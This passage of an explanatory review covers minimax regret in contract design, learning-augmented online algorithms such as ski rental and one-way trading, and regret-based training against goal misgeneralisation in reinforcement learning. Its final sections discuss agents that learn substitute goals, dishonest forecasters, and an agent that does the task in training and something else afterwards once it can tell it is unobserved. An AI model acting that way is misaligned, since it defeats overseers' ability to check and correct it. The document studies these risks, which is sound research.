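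Randomisation therefore has a smaller role than in project choice. Lotteries and menus each reduce regret in some contract problems, but a single fixed contract already achieves the best possible dependence on d. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that even approximating the lowest regret a fixed contract can achieve is computationally hard in general, though they give efficient methods for several special cases.

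A principal who hires repeatedly can also learn the agent's cost of effort. Poiani and Bernasconi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study regret, the principal's total loss over T rounds of hiring. If the agent has two actions and a fixed but unknown cost of effort, the best guarantee for regret grows in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Their method tries different contracts to narrow down the cost, then settles on a contract with a margin for error. If the cost can change arbitrarily between rounds, regret grows faster, in proportion to T^(2/3).

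## Algorithms that use untrusted predictions

Computer scientists study a problem in which a principal receives a forecast from a machine-learning model as advice. The forecast may be perfect or worthless, and the principal can only decide how far to act on it. The principal cannot influence the forecast, whereas headquarters could change what a division proposed by changing the odds of approval, and a principal who hires an agent can change its effort through pay.

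The principal here runs an *online algorithm*, a procedure that has to act before it has seen all of its input. A trader who must accept or refuse today's price without knowing tomorrow's faces an online problem. Theorists judge such a procedure by a ratio: its cost divided by what someone who knew the whole input in advance would have paid. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, add a forecast, assume nothing about its accuracy, and measure two guarantees:

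- *Consistency* is the largest ratio that can occur when the forecast is exactly right.
- *Robustness* is the largest ratio that can occur whatever the forecast.

Lower is better for both robustness and consistency, and 1 is perfect. Robustness is a worst-case measure in the usual sense. Consistency is the best case over the forecast but still the worst case over the facts. It therefore separates the adviser's quality from the state of the world, unlike the hospital's best-case payoff.

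### Renting or buying

A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $b, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Firms face the same choice between paying for cloud servers on demand and reserving them for a year. With hindsight, the skier would buy at once if the season lasts at least b days and rent throughout otherwise. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent until the rent adds up to $b and then buy, which never costs more than twice what the skier would have spent with hindsight.

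A skier who trusts the forecast completely buys on the first day if the forecast is b days or more, and otherwise never buys. This plan has a consistency of 1. But if the forecast is under b days and the season runs long, the skier keeps paying rent, and the ratio has no upper limit.

Kumar and colleagues' rule uses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. The skier buys after λb days if the forecast is at least b, and after b/λ days if it is less. Suppose skis cost 100 and λ = 1/2, so that the skier buys after 50 days or after 200. Ignoring the rounding to whole days, there are four cases to check:

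- The forecast is long and correct. The skier pays 50 in rent and 100 for the skis, compared with 100 in hindsight. The ratio is (λb + b)/b = 1 + λ, or 1.5.
- The forecast is short and correct. The skier rents throughout, which is also the best plan in hindsight, so the ratio is 1.
- The forecast is long, but the season ends just after the skier buys. The cost is 150 compared with 50, and the ratio is (λb + b)/(λb) = 1 + 1/λ, or 3.
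- The forecast is short, but the season runs past day 200. The cost is 300 compared with 100, and the ratio is (b/λ + b)/b = 1 + 1/λ, again 3.

The rule therefore has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ. As λ varies, these pairs trace the hyperbola (consistency − 1) × (robustness − 1) = 1.

A coin toss between this rule's most cautious setting and complete trust in the forecast is useless, because any chance of complete trust makes the ratio unbounded. A fairer comparison is a coin toss between λ = 1, which ignores the forecast, and λ = 0.1.

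| λ | Consistency | Robustness | Robustness of a coin toss with the same consistency | Hurwicz weight η that selects this λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 and above |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 0.01 |

The curve bends well below the straight line because the skier can adjust the date of purchase in small steps, as the triage doctor could adjust the evidence needed for a test. The last column comes from minimising η(1 + 1/λ) + (1 − η)(1 + λ), which gives λ = √(η/(1 − η)) when η is below 1/2. A skier with λ = 1/2 therefore puts a weight of one fifth on the worst case. Under maximin the skier ignores the forecast, as the doctor and the hospital did.

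#### What the lower bound proves

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof that no deterministic rule can do better on both measures, at least when b is large. The proof starts from a fixed, very long forecast, for which the rule must name a single day to buy.

1. If the season really is long, a consistency of 1 + λ allows at most λb days of rent before the purchase.
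2. The skier can't tell a season that will end on the day of the purchase from one that will continue. If it ends that day, the skier has paid for skis and rent, while the best plan was to rent for at most λb days. The ratio is at least 1 + 1/λ.

So the trade-off between gaining from a correct prediction and limiting the harm from a wrong one comes from the problem, and no better rule can remove it. The same trade-off appears in the network problem studied in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026), where an algorithm must select points so that every link touches a selected point. If all the links meet at one central point, selecting the centre is like buying, and selecting the outer points one by one is like renting. No deterministic algorithm can beat the pair of guarantees 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ there either.

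Randomising the date of purchase gets below the curve, because nobody can arrange for the season to end on the day the skier buys. With a robustness of 3, Kumar and colleagues' random rule has a consistency of about 1.22 instead of 1.5, and Wei and Zhang prove that this is the best possible when b is large. Both guarantees are averages over the random choice of date. When skis cost 100 and the forecast is for a long season, the rule has about a 2% chance of buying on the first day. If the season then ended, the skier would have paid 100 times the lowest possible cost, whereas the deterministic rule never costs more than 3 times that minimum.

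#### Scheduling jobs

The newest exact frontier is for scheduling jobs of unknown length on one machine to minimize the sum of their finishing times. Running the shortest jobs first is best. With jobs of one hour and ten hours, the finishing times add up to 12 hours if the short job goes first and 21 if it goes last. Without a forecast, the best plan shares the machine equally among the unfinished jobs and has a ratio of 2.

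The first method for using a forecast ran equal sharing and the predicted schedule side by side at fixed rates. With a robustness of 5, its consistency is 1.33. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, reduce that to 1.05 and prove that no deterministic algorithm with the same robustness can do better. Their algorithm repeatedly calculates the lowest possible total completion time if every unfinished job ended at that moment. While its own total is less than five times that amount, it follows the forecast at full speed. Otherwise, it spends just enough time on the other jobs to stay within the limit. The fixed split does worse because it spends time on the other jobs even when its total is below the limit. Every deterministic algorithm with a robustness of 5 has to respect this limit, because the jobs might all end at any moment.

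Randomising helps here too if the forecast gives the jobs' lengths. Whether it helps when the forecast gives only their order is still open.

### Near misses

Consistency is an algorithm's guarantee when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is its guarantee for any forecast. If the forecast is off by even a tenth of a percent, only the robustness guarantee applies. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call an algorithm *brittle* if arbitrarily small errors can worsen its ratio to its robustness.

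The skier's rule isn't brittle. If a season forecast at 100 days lasts 90, the skier with λ = 1/2 pays 150 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.67. But *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues) proves that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for one-way trading is brittle.

In this problem, a trader has one dollar to change into euros. Rates between 1 and, say, 100 arrive one at a time, and the trader decides how much to change at each. The trader must change whatever is left at the last rate, which may be 1. The forecast predicts the highest rate, and the ratio is the actual highest rate divided by the euros the trader ends up with. According to the formula in *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021), a trader who wants a robustness of 4 can have a consistency of about 2.67 at best.

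To guarantee a robustness of 4, the trader must always be able to end with at least a quarter of the highest rate so far, even if the market collapses next. While rates climb towards the forecast peak, the trader converts just enough to maintain this guarantee and saves the rest for the peak. If the forecast is 50, then by the time the rate has almost reached 50, the trader has converted 70% of the dollar and would end with 12.5 euros after a collapse. If the rate reaches 50, the trader converts the other 30% at that rate and ends with 27.3 euros. If the rate instead peaks at 49.9 and collapses, the trader converts the 30% at a rate of 1 and ends with 12.5 euros, compared with 13.8 had the trader ignored the forecast.

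Changing more money as the rate rises would reduce the loss if the rate fell before reaching the forecast peak, but no algorithm on the frontier can do this. Elenter and colleagues point out that any money changed early, beyond the minimum that robustness requires, would have earned more at the forecast peak. An algorithm that changes extra money early could therefore improve its consistency by waiting, without losing robustness, so it isn't on the frontier. Optimising only for perfect forecasts and the worst case leaves no extra protection when the forecast is partly wrong.

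#### Requiring a gradual decline

An algorithm is *smooth* if its guarantee worsens gradually as the error grows. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), stresses that smoothness and robustness are separate properties. The skier who trusts the forecast completely never pays more than the hindsight cost plus the error in days, so that plan is smooth, but it has no robustness because the error can be arbitrarily large.

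Elenter and colleagues let the trader specify a *profile*, the highest acceptable ratio for each range of actual peaks. Their method checks whether any algorithm can meet the profile and, if so, produces one. For example, the trader could ask for a single ratio whenever the peak is within 10% of the forecast and a ratio of 4 elsewhere. With a forecast of 50, the method achieves 2.10 between 45 and 55, mainly by exchanging 23% of the dollar as soon as the rate reaches 45. The table shows how many euros the trader ends with if rates rise steadily to the peak and then collapse.

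| Actual peak | Frontier algorithm | With the 10% profile | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.9 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| 45 | 11.3 | 21.4 | 12.4 |
| 49.9 | 12.5 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 27.3 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| 55 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 15.2 |

The profile costs 3.5 euros if the forecast is perfect and gains 11 euros if the peak falls just short of the forecast. The sharp drop remains, but it moves to 45. A profile with more steps would make the decline more gradual, but the trader has to decide how wide a margin to pay for, and the theory provides no way to choose it.

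Elenter and colleagues tested a 10% profile on 100 random rise-and-collapse sequences. It did 22% better than the frontier algorithm on average. It did 20% to 50% better when the peak fell short of the forecast and 10% to 20% worse when the peak exceeded it. It also did better on 12 of 20 Bitcoin price sequences, by roughly 15% to 30%, and worse on the other 8, by at most about 10%.

Adding randomness to how an algorithm uses a prediction can also make it less sensitive to small errors. Benomar and Perchet (2025) study a frontier algorithm for finding an object on a long road when the searcher doesn't know which way it lies. The searcher goes exactly as far as the forecast position before turning back. With one setting of the algorithm, the searcher walks about three times the object's distance if the forecast is right, but about nine times if the object is one step further on, because the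 searcher turns round just before reaching it and explores the other direction before coming back. Going a random distance past the forecast position avoids this jump. With a modest amount of randomness, the consistency rises from 3 to 3.2, the robustness stays at 9, and an error of 1% leads to a ratio of at most 4.4.

#### Smoothness for free

In some problems, a brittle algorithm can be replaced by a less brittle one with the same consistency and robustness. Suppose a trader must sell one item at a single price between 1 and 100, again with a forecast of the highest price. On the best frontier, consistency times robustness equals 100, so a robustness of 20 goes with a consistency of 5. An earlier algorithm on this frontier sets a minimum selling price of about 7.4 if the forecast is just below 20, but 20 if the forecast is 20 or more. If the forecast is 20 and the highest price is 19.9,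 the price never reaches the minimum and the trader may have to sell for 1.

*Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to this jump. Its algorithm instead raises the asking price linearly, from 5 to 20 as the forecast goes from 5 to 100, and has the same consistency and robustness. This works because a range of asking prices achieves the best pair, whereas the best pair in one-way trading leaves no such freedom. Even so, errors do more harm when the algorithm trusts the forecast more. With a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 50, a 10% error can raise the guaranteed ratio from 2 to 3.3. The paper proves that no deterministic algorithm with this pair can offer a guarantee of the same form that worsens more slowly as the error grows.

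Benomar and Perchet's scheduling algorithm tolerates small errors in another way, by using only the predicted order of the jobs. Errors in the predicted lengths do no harm as long as the order is right. A competing algorithm uses the predicted lengths and returns to equal sharing at the first error. Forecasts of job length are never exact, so in practice that algorithm's users would hardly benefit from the forecast.

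### Measures that count the errors in between

If the two extremes don't determine which algorithm is best, choosing one requires another criterion. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) still requires a minimum level of robustness but replaces consistency with one of three measures.

Two of these compare the algorithm with an ideal one that knows the input but must still offer the same robustness on every other input. For example, if skis cost 10 and the required robustness is 5, the skier must buy between day 2.5 and day 40. The ideal skier rents throughout a season of up to 12.5 days and buys on day 2.5 in a longer one, so even the ideal ratio is 1.25 in a long season. *Maximum distance* is the largest gap between the algorithm's ratio and the ideal ratio over the possible inputs, and *average distance* is the mean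 gap. The designer can give some errors more weight than others.

Maximum distance is a form of minimax regret with a more lenient benchmark, since the ideal algorithm also gives up some performance to protect against bad predictions. If the season could have any length and all errors count equally, a skier who minimises maximum distance can do no better than buy on day 10, as if there were no forecast. Average distance resembles expected utility with equal probabilities.

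The remaining measure requires a forecast in the form of a probability distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk*, a tool from finance, is the average result over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. When the fraction includes all outcomes, the measure equals the ordinary expected value, and as the fraction approaches zero, it becomes the worst case within the forecast range. The designer can therefore set a criterion between expected utility and maximin by choosing the fraction. Unlike the Hurwicz weight, this measure takes account of outcomes between the best and the worst.

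In the ski experiments, skis cost 10, the required robustness was 5, and the season could differ from the forecast by up to 90%. The average-distance algorithm had an average ratio of 1.34, and the value-at-risk versions had 1.34 to 1.37. Three frontier algorithms had 1.68, 2.19 and 2.22. The selling problem, with prices up to 1,000 and a robustness of 100, gave a more mixed picture:

| Algorithm | Average ratio (lower is better) | Expected profit |
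|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | 4.39 | 15.6 |
| Average distance | 4.45 | 20.5 |
| Value-at-risk, worst 10% of outcomes | 6.02 | 27.5 |
| Value-at-risk, worst 90% of outcomes | 9.77 | 35.8 |
| Frontier algorithm with a moderate asking price | 4.63 | 13.9 |
| Frontier algorithm that asks for the forecast price | 15.69 | 28.0 |
| Algorithm that assumes a known limit on the error | 10.01 | 5.5 |

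The ranking of the algorithms depends heavily on the measure. The algorithm with the highest profit has an average ratio more than twice the lowest, because it sometimes misses the peak and sells at a price of 1.

Part of the improvement also comes from extra information. The new algorithms took as input how far the season's length or the price could stray from the forecast, and the experiments drew the true values from that same range. The frontier algorithms for the ski problem used only whether the forecast was above or below 10. A designer who doesn't know the likely errors should expect a smaller gain.

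### Tuning the tradeoff to each forecast

Consistency and robustness each measure performance under the least favourable forecast, so an algorithm can achieve the best trade-off between them and still handle other forecasts badly. For example, when skis cost 100 and λ = 1/2, the skier's rule is to wait until day 200 to buy if the forecast is for a short season. Buying on day 100 would be just as good if the forecast is right, since the season would be over by then, and it would lower the worst-case ratio from 3 to 2.

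Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, remove such waste in two steps. Given a limit on robustness, they find the best consistency available for the specific forecast. Among the choices that achieve it, they then pick the one with the best robustness. This resembles Dworczak and Pavan's method, except that once the limit on robustness is met, the favourable case comes first and the worst case breaks ties. For short forecasts, the product of the consistency and robustness ratios falls by a factor of (1 + 1/λ)/2, which is 1.5 at λ = 1/2 and grows without bound as λ approaches 0.

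With a forecast of 120 days, the two steps improve both ratios. The original rule buys on day 50, for a ratio of 1.5 if the forecast is right and 3 in the worst case. Renting until just after day 120 costs 120 if the forecast is right, a ratio of 1.2. In the worst case, the season continues and the skier pays 220 instead of 100, a ratio of 2.2.

These gains don't require any information about the forecaster, but they can make near misses worse. If the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 101, following the original rule means renting throughout and costs 101, while following the tuned rule means buying on day 100 and costs about 200. To address this, Li and colleagues propose counting a forecast as right if it is within a chosen margin, and they find the best tradeoff under that definition for the selling problem. In tests on computer power management and trading a volatility index, their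 algorithms improved on earlier ones for most forecasts.

### How far a forecaster resembles an agent

Robustness covers every possible forecast, whether a bad one comes from a faulty model or an enemy. Elenter and colleagues attribute the worst-case forecast to a "malicious oracle". Even an enemy who knew the skier's rule and the length of the season could not push the ratio above 1 + 1/λ, and could reach that limit only in certain seasons. If the season lasts 80 days, a false forecast of a long season makes the skier with λ = 1/2 pay 150 instead of 80, a ratio of about 1.9, which is below the limit of 3.

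Consistency corresponds less closely to an aligned agent. Dworczak and Smolin's aligned AI reports its honest belief, and the doctor's payoff already accounts for its honest mistakes. Consistency also requires the forecast to be correct. If a well-meaning forecaster predicts a peak of 50 and the actual peak is 49.9, the trader ends with 12.5 euros, the same minimum the trader had secured against a hostile forecaster.

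The analogy doesn't cover incentives, because in these models the forecast doesn't depend on the rule the principal has chosen. Suppose the forecast comes from the shop that sells the skis. Under the rule with λ = 1/2, a long forecast makes the skier buy after 50 days instead of 200, so the shop will forecast a long season every year. The robustness of 3 still holds, but the forecast now carries no information, and a skier who ignored it would have a guarantee of 2. The skier can only choose how much weight to give the forecast, and no value of λ gives the shop a reason to be honest.

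Zhao and colleagues treat mechanism design, the study of rules for participants with their own aims, as a separate domain of the field. They list errors caused by the system's own behavior as an open problem, and caution that these guarantees don't automatically extend to advice from a language model. Free text has no standard measure of error, so someone would first have to define one and prove a new result for it.

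## Training by minimax regret when the learned goal is uncertain

In the cases so far, the principal took the agent as given and decided how much to rely on it. A principal who trains an AI agent also influences the agent's goal. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts in many practice situations, and a training program strengthens the behavior that earned reward. The principal chooses the reward but can't directly see which goal the agent has learned.

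### Two goals with the same reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Running right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

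They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one the principal rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same example. It distinguishes the problem from *goal misspecification*, in which the stated goal is a poor proxy for what the developer wants, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct.

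An agent with a substitute goal isn't hostile, and it is worth as much to the principal as an aligned agent as long as the coin stays at the end of the level. Its good record on such levels is therefore no evidence that it is aligned.

It is also hard to guess which substitute an agent will learn, because substitute goals follow patterns that seem to depend on the setting. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, and found that shape tended to matter more. Using one score per object, they could predict which object an agent would choose more often for about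 90% of unseen pairs. Goals from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different goal.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But someone had to realise that the coin's position needed to vary. In a complex environment, the principal may not know which situations would distinguish the two goals, or how rarely they occur in training.

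### Average payoff and largest regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask which training objective works best when such situations are rare. They sort levels into two kinds. In an ordinary level, any agent that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended goal. In a telling level, some agent that is optimal for the substitute goal falls well short on the intended one.

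The main example is a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training levels, and that reaching it is always worth 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, and a mouse that looks for the cheese averages 1. Real training doesn't find the exact best agent. If it stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce either mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the levels after training, the corner-seeker's average drops to 0.10.

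Their first theorem generalises this. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the share of telling levels is no larger than the tolerance at which training stops, then training would accept at least one agent that pursues the substitute goal in every level. The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce such an agent. That depends on how easy each goal is to learn.

In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, chooses the training levels. It searches for levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score in that level, is largest. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Levels that distinguish seeking the corner from seeking the cheese become common, and the corner-seeker's average payoff in training falls from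 0.99 towards 0. The objective, *minimax expected regret*, is to find the agent whose largest expected regret, over every possible mix of levels, is as small as possible.

The second theorem is that an agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible payoff under any mix of levels it may meet later. The proof is short:

1. The agent sees the whole level before it acts, so an ideal agent could do the best thing in each one. The lowest achievable value of the largest regret is therefore 0.
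2. An agent within ε of that optimum has an expected regret of at most ε under every mix of levels.
3. The levels it meets after training are one such mix.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only agents within ε of this optimum are within ε of the best payoff under every mix. The theorem therefore identifies the right target, but it assumes that training can reach it, which is the hard part. Getting within 0.02 of the best score in every level is much harder than getting within 0.02 on average, so the same tolerance in the two theorems represents different amounts of training. If training could find the exact optimum, the ordinary objective would also rule out the corner-seeker whenever telling levels had any positive share.

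#### What the guarantee assumes

The principal must be able to generate in training every kind of level that will matter later, and the reward must be correct in the levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned. The second condition is easy to meet in a maze, but in practice a principal who did not foresee a situation may also have written a reward that is wrong there. The adversary may find less than the largest regret, but any shortfall adds to the agent's possible loss.

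The agent must also see everything relevant about the level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, the mouse can open only one, and nothing indicates which is right. Choosing at random leaves a regret of 1/2, and no mouse can do better. A mouse that also loses up to 1/2 in fully visible mazes still satisfies minimax regret, because its largest regret is no higher. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent's regret is within this bound everywhere, the adversary selects only levels where regret cannot be reduced further, and learning stagnates.

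Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest fixing this with a lexicographic refinement, in which training first minimizes the largest regret and then reduces regret in the remaining levels. Dworczak and Pavan's prosecutor similarly broke ties among policies that were equally good in the worst case.

### Why the adversary doesn't simply minimise the payoff

Maximin seems to call for an adversary that makes the agent's payoff as low as possible. The easiest way to do that in a maze is to wall off the cheese. The agent then gets no payoff no matter what it does, so training has no successes to reinforce.

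Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, made this argument when they introduced regret for designing training environments. They match the methods to the rules that Milnor compared: choosing environments uniformly at random corresponds to equal probabilities, and an adversary that minimises payoff corresponds to maximin. One of their examples has two agents and two environments:

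| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No agent can succeed in environment 2. Maximin selects agent A because A scores one point more than B there, even though A scores 100 points less in environment 1, while minimax regret selects B.

In a second example, one agent scores 75 in each of five environments. Each of five specialists scores 100 in four of the environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each specialist. Whatever the probabilities of the environments, at least one specialist averages 80 or more, so maximising expected payoff means accepting an agent that sometimes fails. Minimax regret picks the reliable agent, whose maximum regret is 25 instead of 100, but only if the principal doesn't randomise. Picking one of the five specialists at random gives an expected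 score of 80 in every environment and a maximum regret of only 20, but it fails a fifth of the time.

To measure regret, Dennis and colleagues train a second agent alongside the first and let the adversary maximise the difference between their scores. The adversary gains nothing by building an impossible maze, because both agents score 0 in it. It gains most from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't, because rewards are higher for reaching the goal quickly. The mazes therefore become harder as the first agent improves.

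In tests on unfamiliar mazes, with 50 trials on each, agents trained by regret solved 40% of trials in one difficult maze and 18% in another. Agents trained with the payoff-minimising adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained in random environments solved none in either maze. The agents had only one goal to learn, so these tests measured ability and did not show whether the regret-maximising adversary would also correct a wrong goal.

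### Testing the objectives in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze tasks on a 13 × 13 grid. They varied the share of telling levels in the underlying supply from one in 100,000 to one in ten, included 0 and 100% for comparison, and scored the agents on telling levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which training on randomly drawn levels began to produce the intended goal.

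| Task and reward | Substitute goal | Ordinary levels | Telling levels | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner: reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish: reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests: open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

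Below these shares, the agents did well in ordinary levels and efficiently reached the corner or the dish in levels where the intended and learned goals called for different behavior. This confirms that they had kept their abilities but learned the wrong goal.

The researchers compared random levels with two regret-based methods. Both methods store up to 4,096 levels and train the agent on those with the highest estimated regret. The simpler method, *prioritised level replay*, can only reuse levels it has drawn from the supply. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for instance by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one, but they could make variants of a telling level that was already stored.

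Each method used one of two estimates of regret. One takes the agent's best score so far in a level and subtracts its current average. The other, the *oracle*, calculates the best possible score exactly.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced the intended goal when 1% of levels were telling, while training on random levels required 10%. ACCEL with the oracle produced the intended goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. At that share, an agent training on random levels in the cheese tasks meets about 16 telling levels among 1.6 million. ACCEL draws about as few from the supply, but it keeps them and makes near-copies.

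Regret-based training also took about twice as long, at 80 minutes per run compared with 40 in the cheese tasks, because estimating regret required playing extra levels. In Cheese on a Dish, 7.5 times as much training on random levels helped when one level in 1,000 was telling, but when fewer were, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did in the standard time.

Maximin failed as Dennis and colleagues had predicted. When the researchers made the same programs search for low payoffs instead of high regret, the cheese was unreachable in around 80% of the stored Cheese in the Corner levels for most training mixes, compared with 18% of ordinary levels in the supply. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

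### Where the regret-based methods failed

Under the theorem, an agent that minimises the largest regret is safe however rare telling levels are in the supply. The weaker methods in the experiments could amplify a telling level only after coming across it, so when such levels were too rare, the agents again learned the substitute goal.

The worst failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the estimate based on the agent's own record did worse than training on random levels. A high score is hard to achieve by luck in a level with only three chests, so the agent's best past score was often far below what was possible. The estimate therefore understated how much the agent had left to learn in these levels, and the program trained on others. Editing levels made the problem worse, because ACCEL followed the bad estimates further than simple replay did.

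The oracle avoided this only because the tasks were small enough to solve outright. For each Keys and Chests level, it checked 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. A principal who could calculate the best possible result for a real task would have much less need for an agent. The oracle results are better read as showing how much a good estimate would help than as offering a method someone could use now.

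The researchers tested 122 cheese positions in one maze and found "blind spots", positions that some otherwise successful agents couldn't handle. Robustness also depended on the strength of the temptation. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and included the cheese's only once. When both appeared once, even training on random levels was fairly robust. The share a method needs is therefore specific to the task, and the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to other systems.

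In a further experiment, ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, and the agent learned the intended goal even though the supply of levels contained none that distinguished that goal from "go to the corner". The principal has to build an environment in which the cheese can move, but doesn't have to know that "go to the corner" is the likely substitute.

### Better estimates of regret

Work in 2026 has concentrated on the weak point that Keys and Chests exposed. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) find that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse as environments grow. They propose a new estimate and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback while building a level. In their experiments, the combination consistently beat existing methods, especially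 in larger environments. They aim to improve generalisation overall, so it is not yet known how much their estimate would help against substitute goals.

*SPADE* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. One model writes practice tasks and a hint of a few sentences for each. That model's reward is the agent's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. In one task the hint raised the score from 0 to 1, and in another from 0.30 to 0.65, so the rewards were 1 and 0.35. If the agent fails even with the hint, the difference is small and the task counts as intractable.

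A hint is a practical substitute for the oracle when the agent lacks an idea, but it may work less well when the agent has the wrong goal. An agent that ignores the hint and pursues its substitute goal will fail with or without it, and the task-writer will conclude that the task is impossible when it actually reveals the agent's wrong goal. More generally, any estimate that relies on what similar agents have achieved can miss a mistake they share. For example, if both of Dennis and colleagues' agents have learned to run to the corner, their scores are equal wherever the cheese is, and the estimated regret is 0.

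### Shaping an agent of unknown alignment

In the mazes, the principal doesn't know which situation will arise, and chooses which agent to create instead of setting rules for an existing one. This changes how much the principal must give up for protection. With only a quota, the hospital had to give up as much possible gain as it avoided in possible loss. A mouse that looks for the cheese is at least as good as a corner-seeker in every maze, including those with the cheese in the corner, so the principal gives up nothing once training has succeeded. The experiments support this, since in both cheese tasks all the regret-based methods produced agents that did as well in ordinary levels as agents trained on random levels. The training does require computing time and the effort of building varied environments. The tradeoff returns when the agent can't see which situation it is in, as with the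 two doors.

None of this gives the principal a value for α, the probability of alignment that Dworczak and Smolin's doctor needed. Success in levels that distinguish the intended goal from particular substitutes is good evidence against those substitutes, but no evidence against a goal that would earn the same reward in every level the principal can produce.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training can produce an agent with an unintended goal when that goal and the intended one call for the same behavior in every training situation but sharply different behavior somewhere else. This holds if the training process may produce any capable agent that does well in training. Choosing training situations by regret can't help, because the agent with the unintended goal has a regret of 0 in all of them.

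The goal "do the task during training and something else afterwards" is of this kind if the agent can tell when training has ended, much as Anthropic's models could sometimes tell when they were being tested. For such an agent, situations after training are levels that the adversary could never generate, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The principal would then have to rely on quotas, limited information or clipped advice, which work even if the principal doesn't know what the agent has learned.
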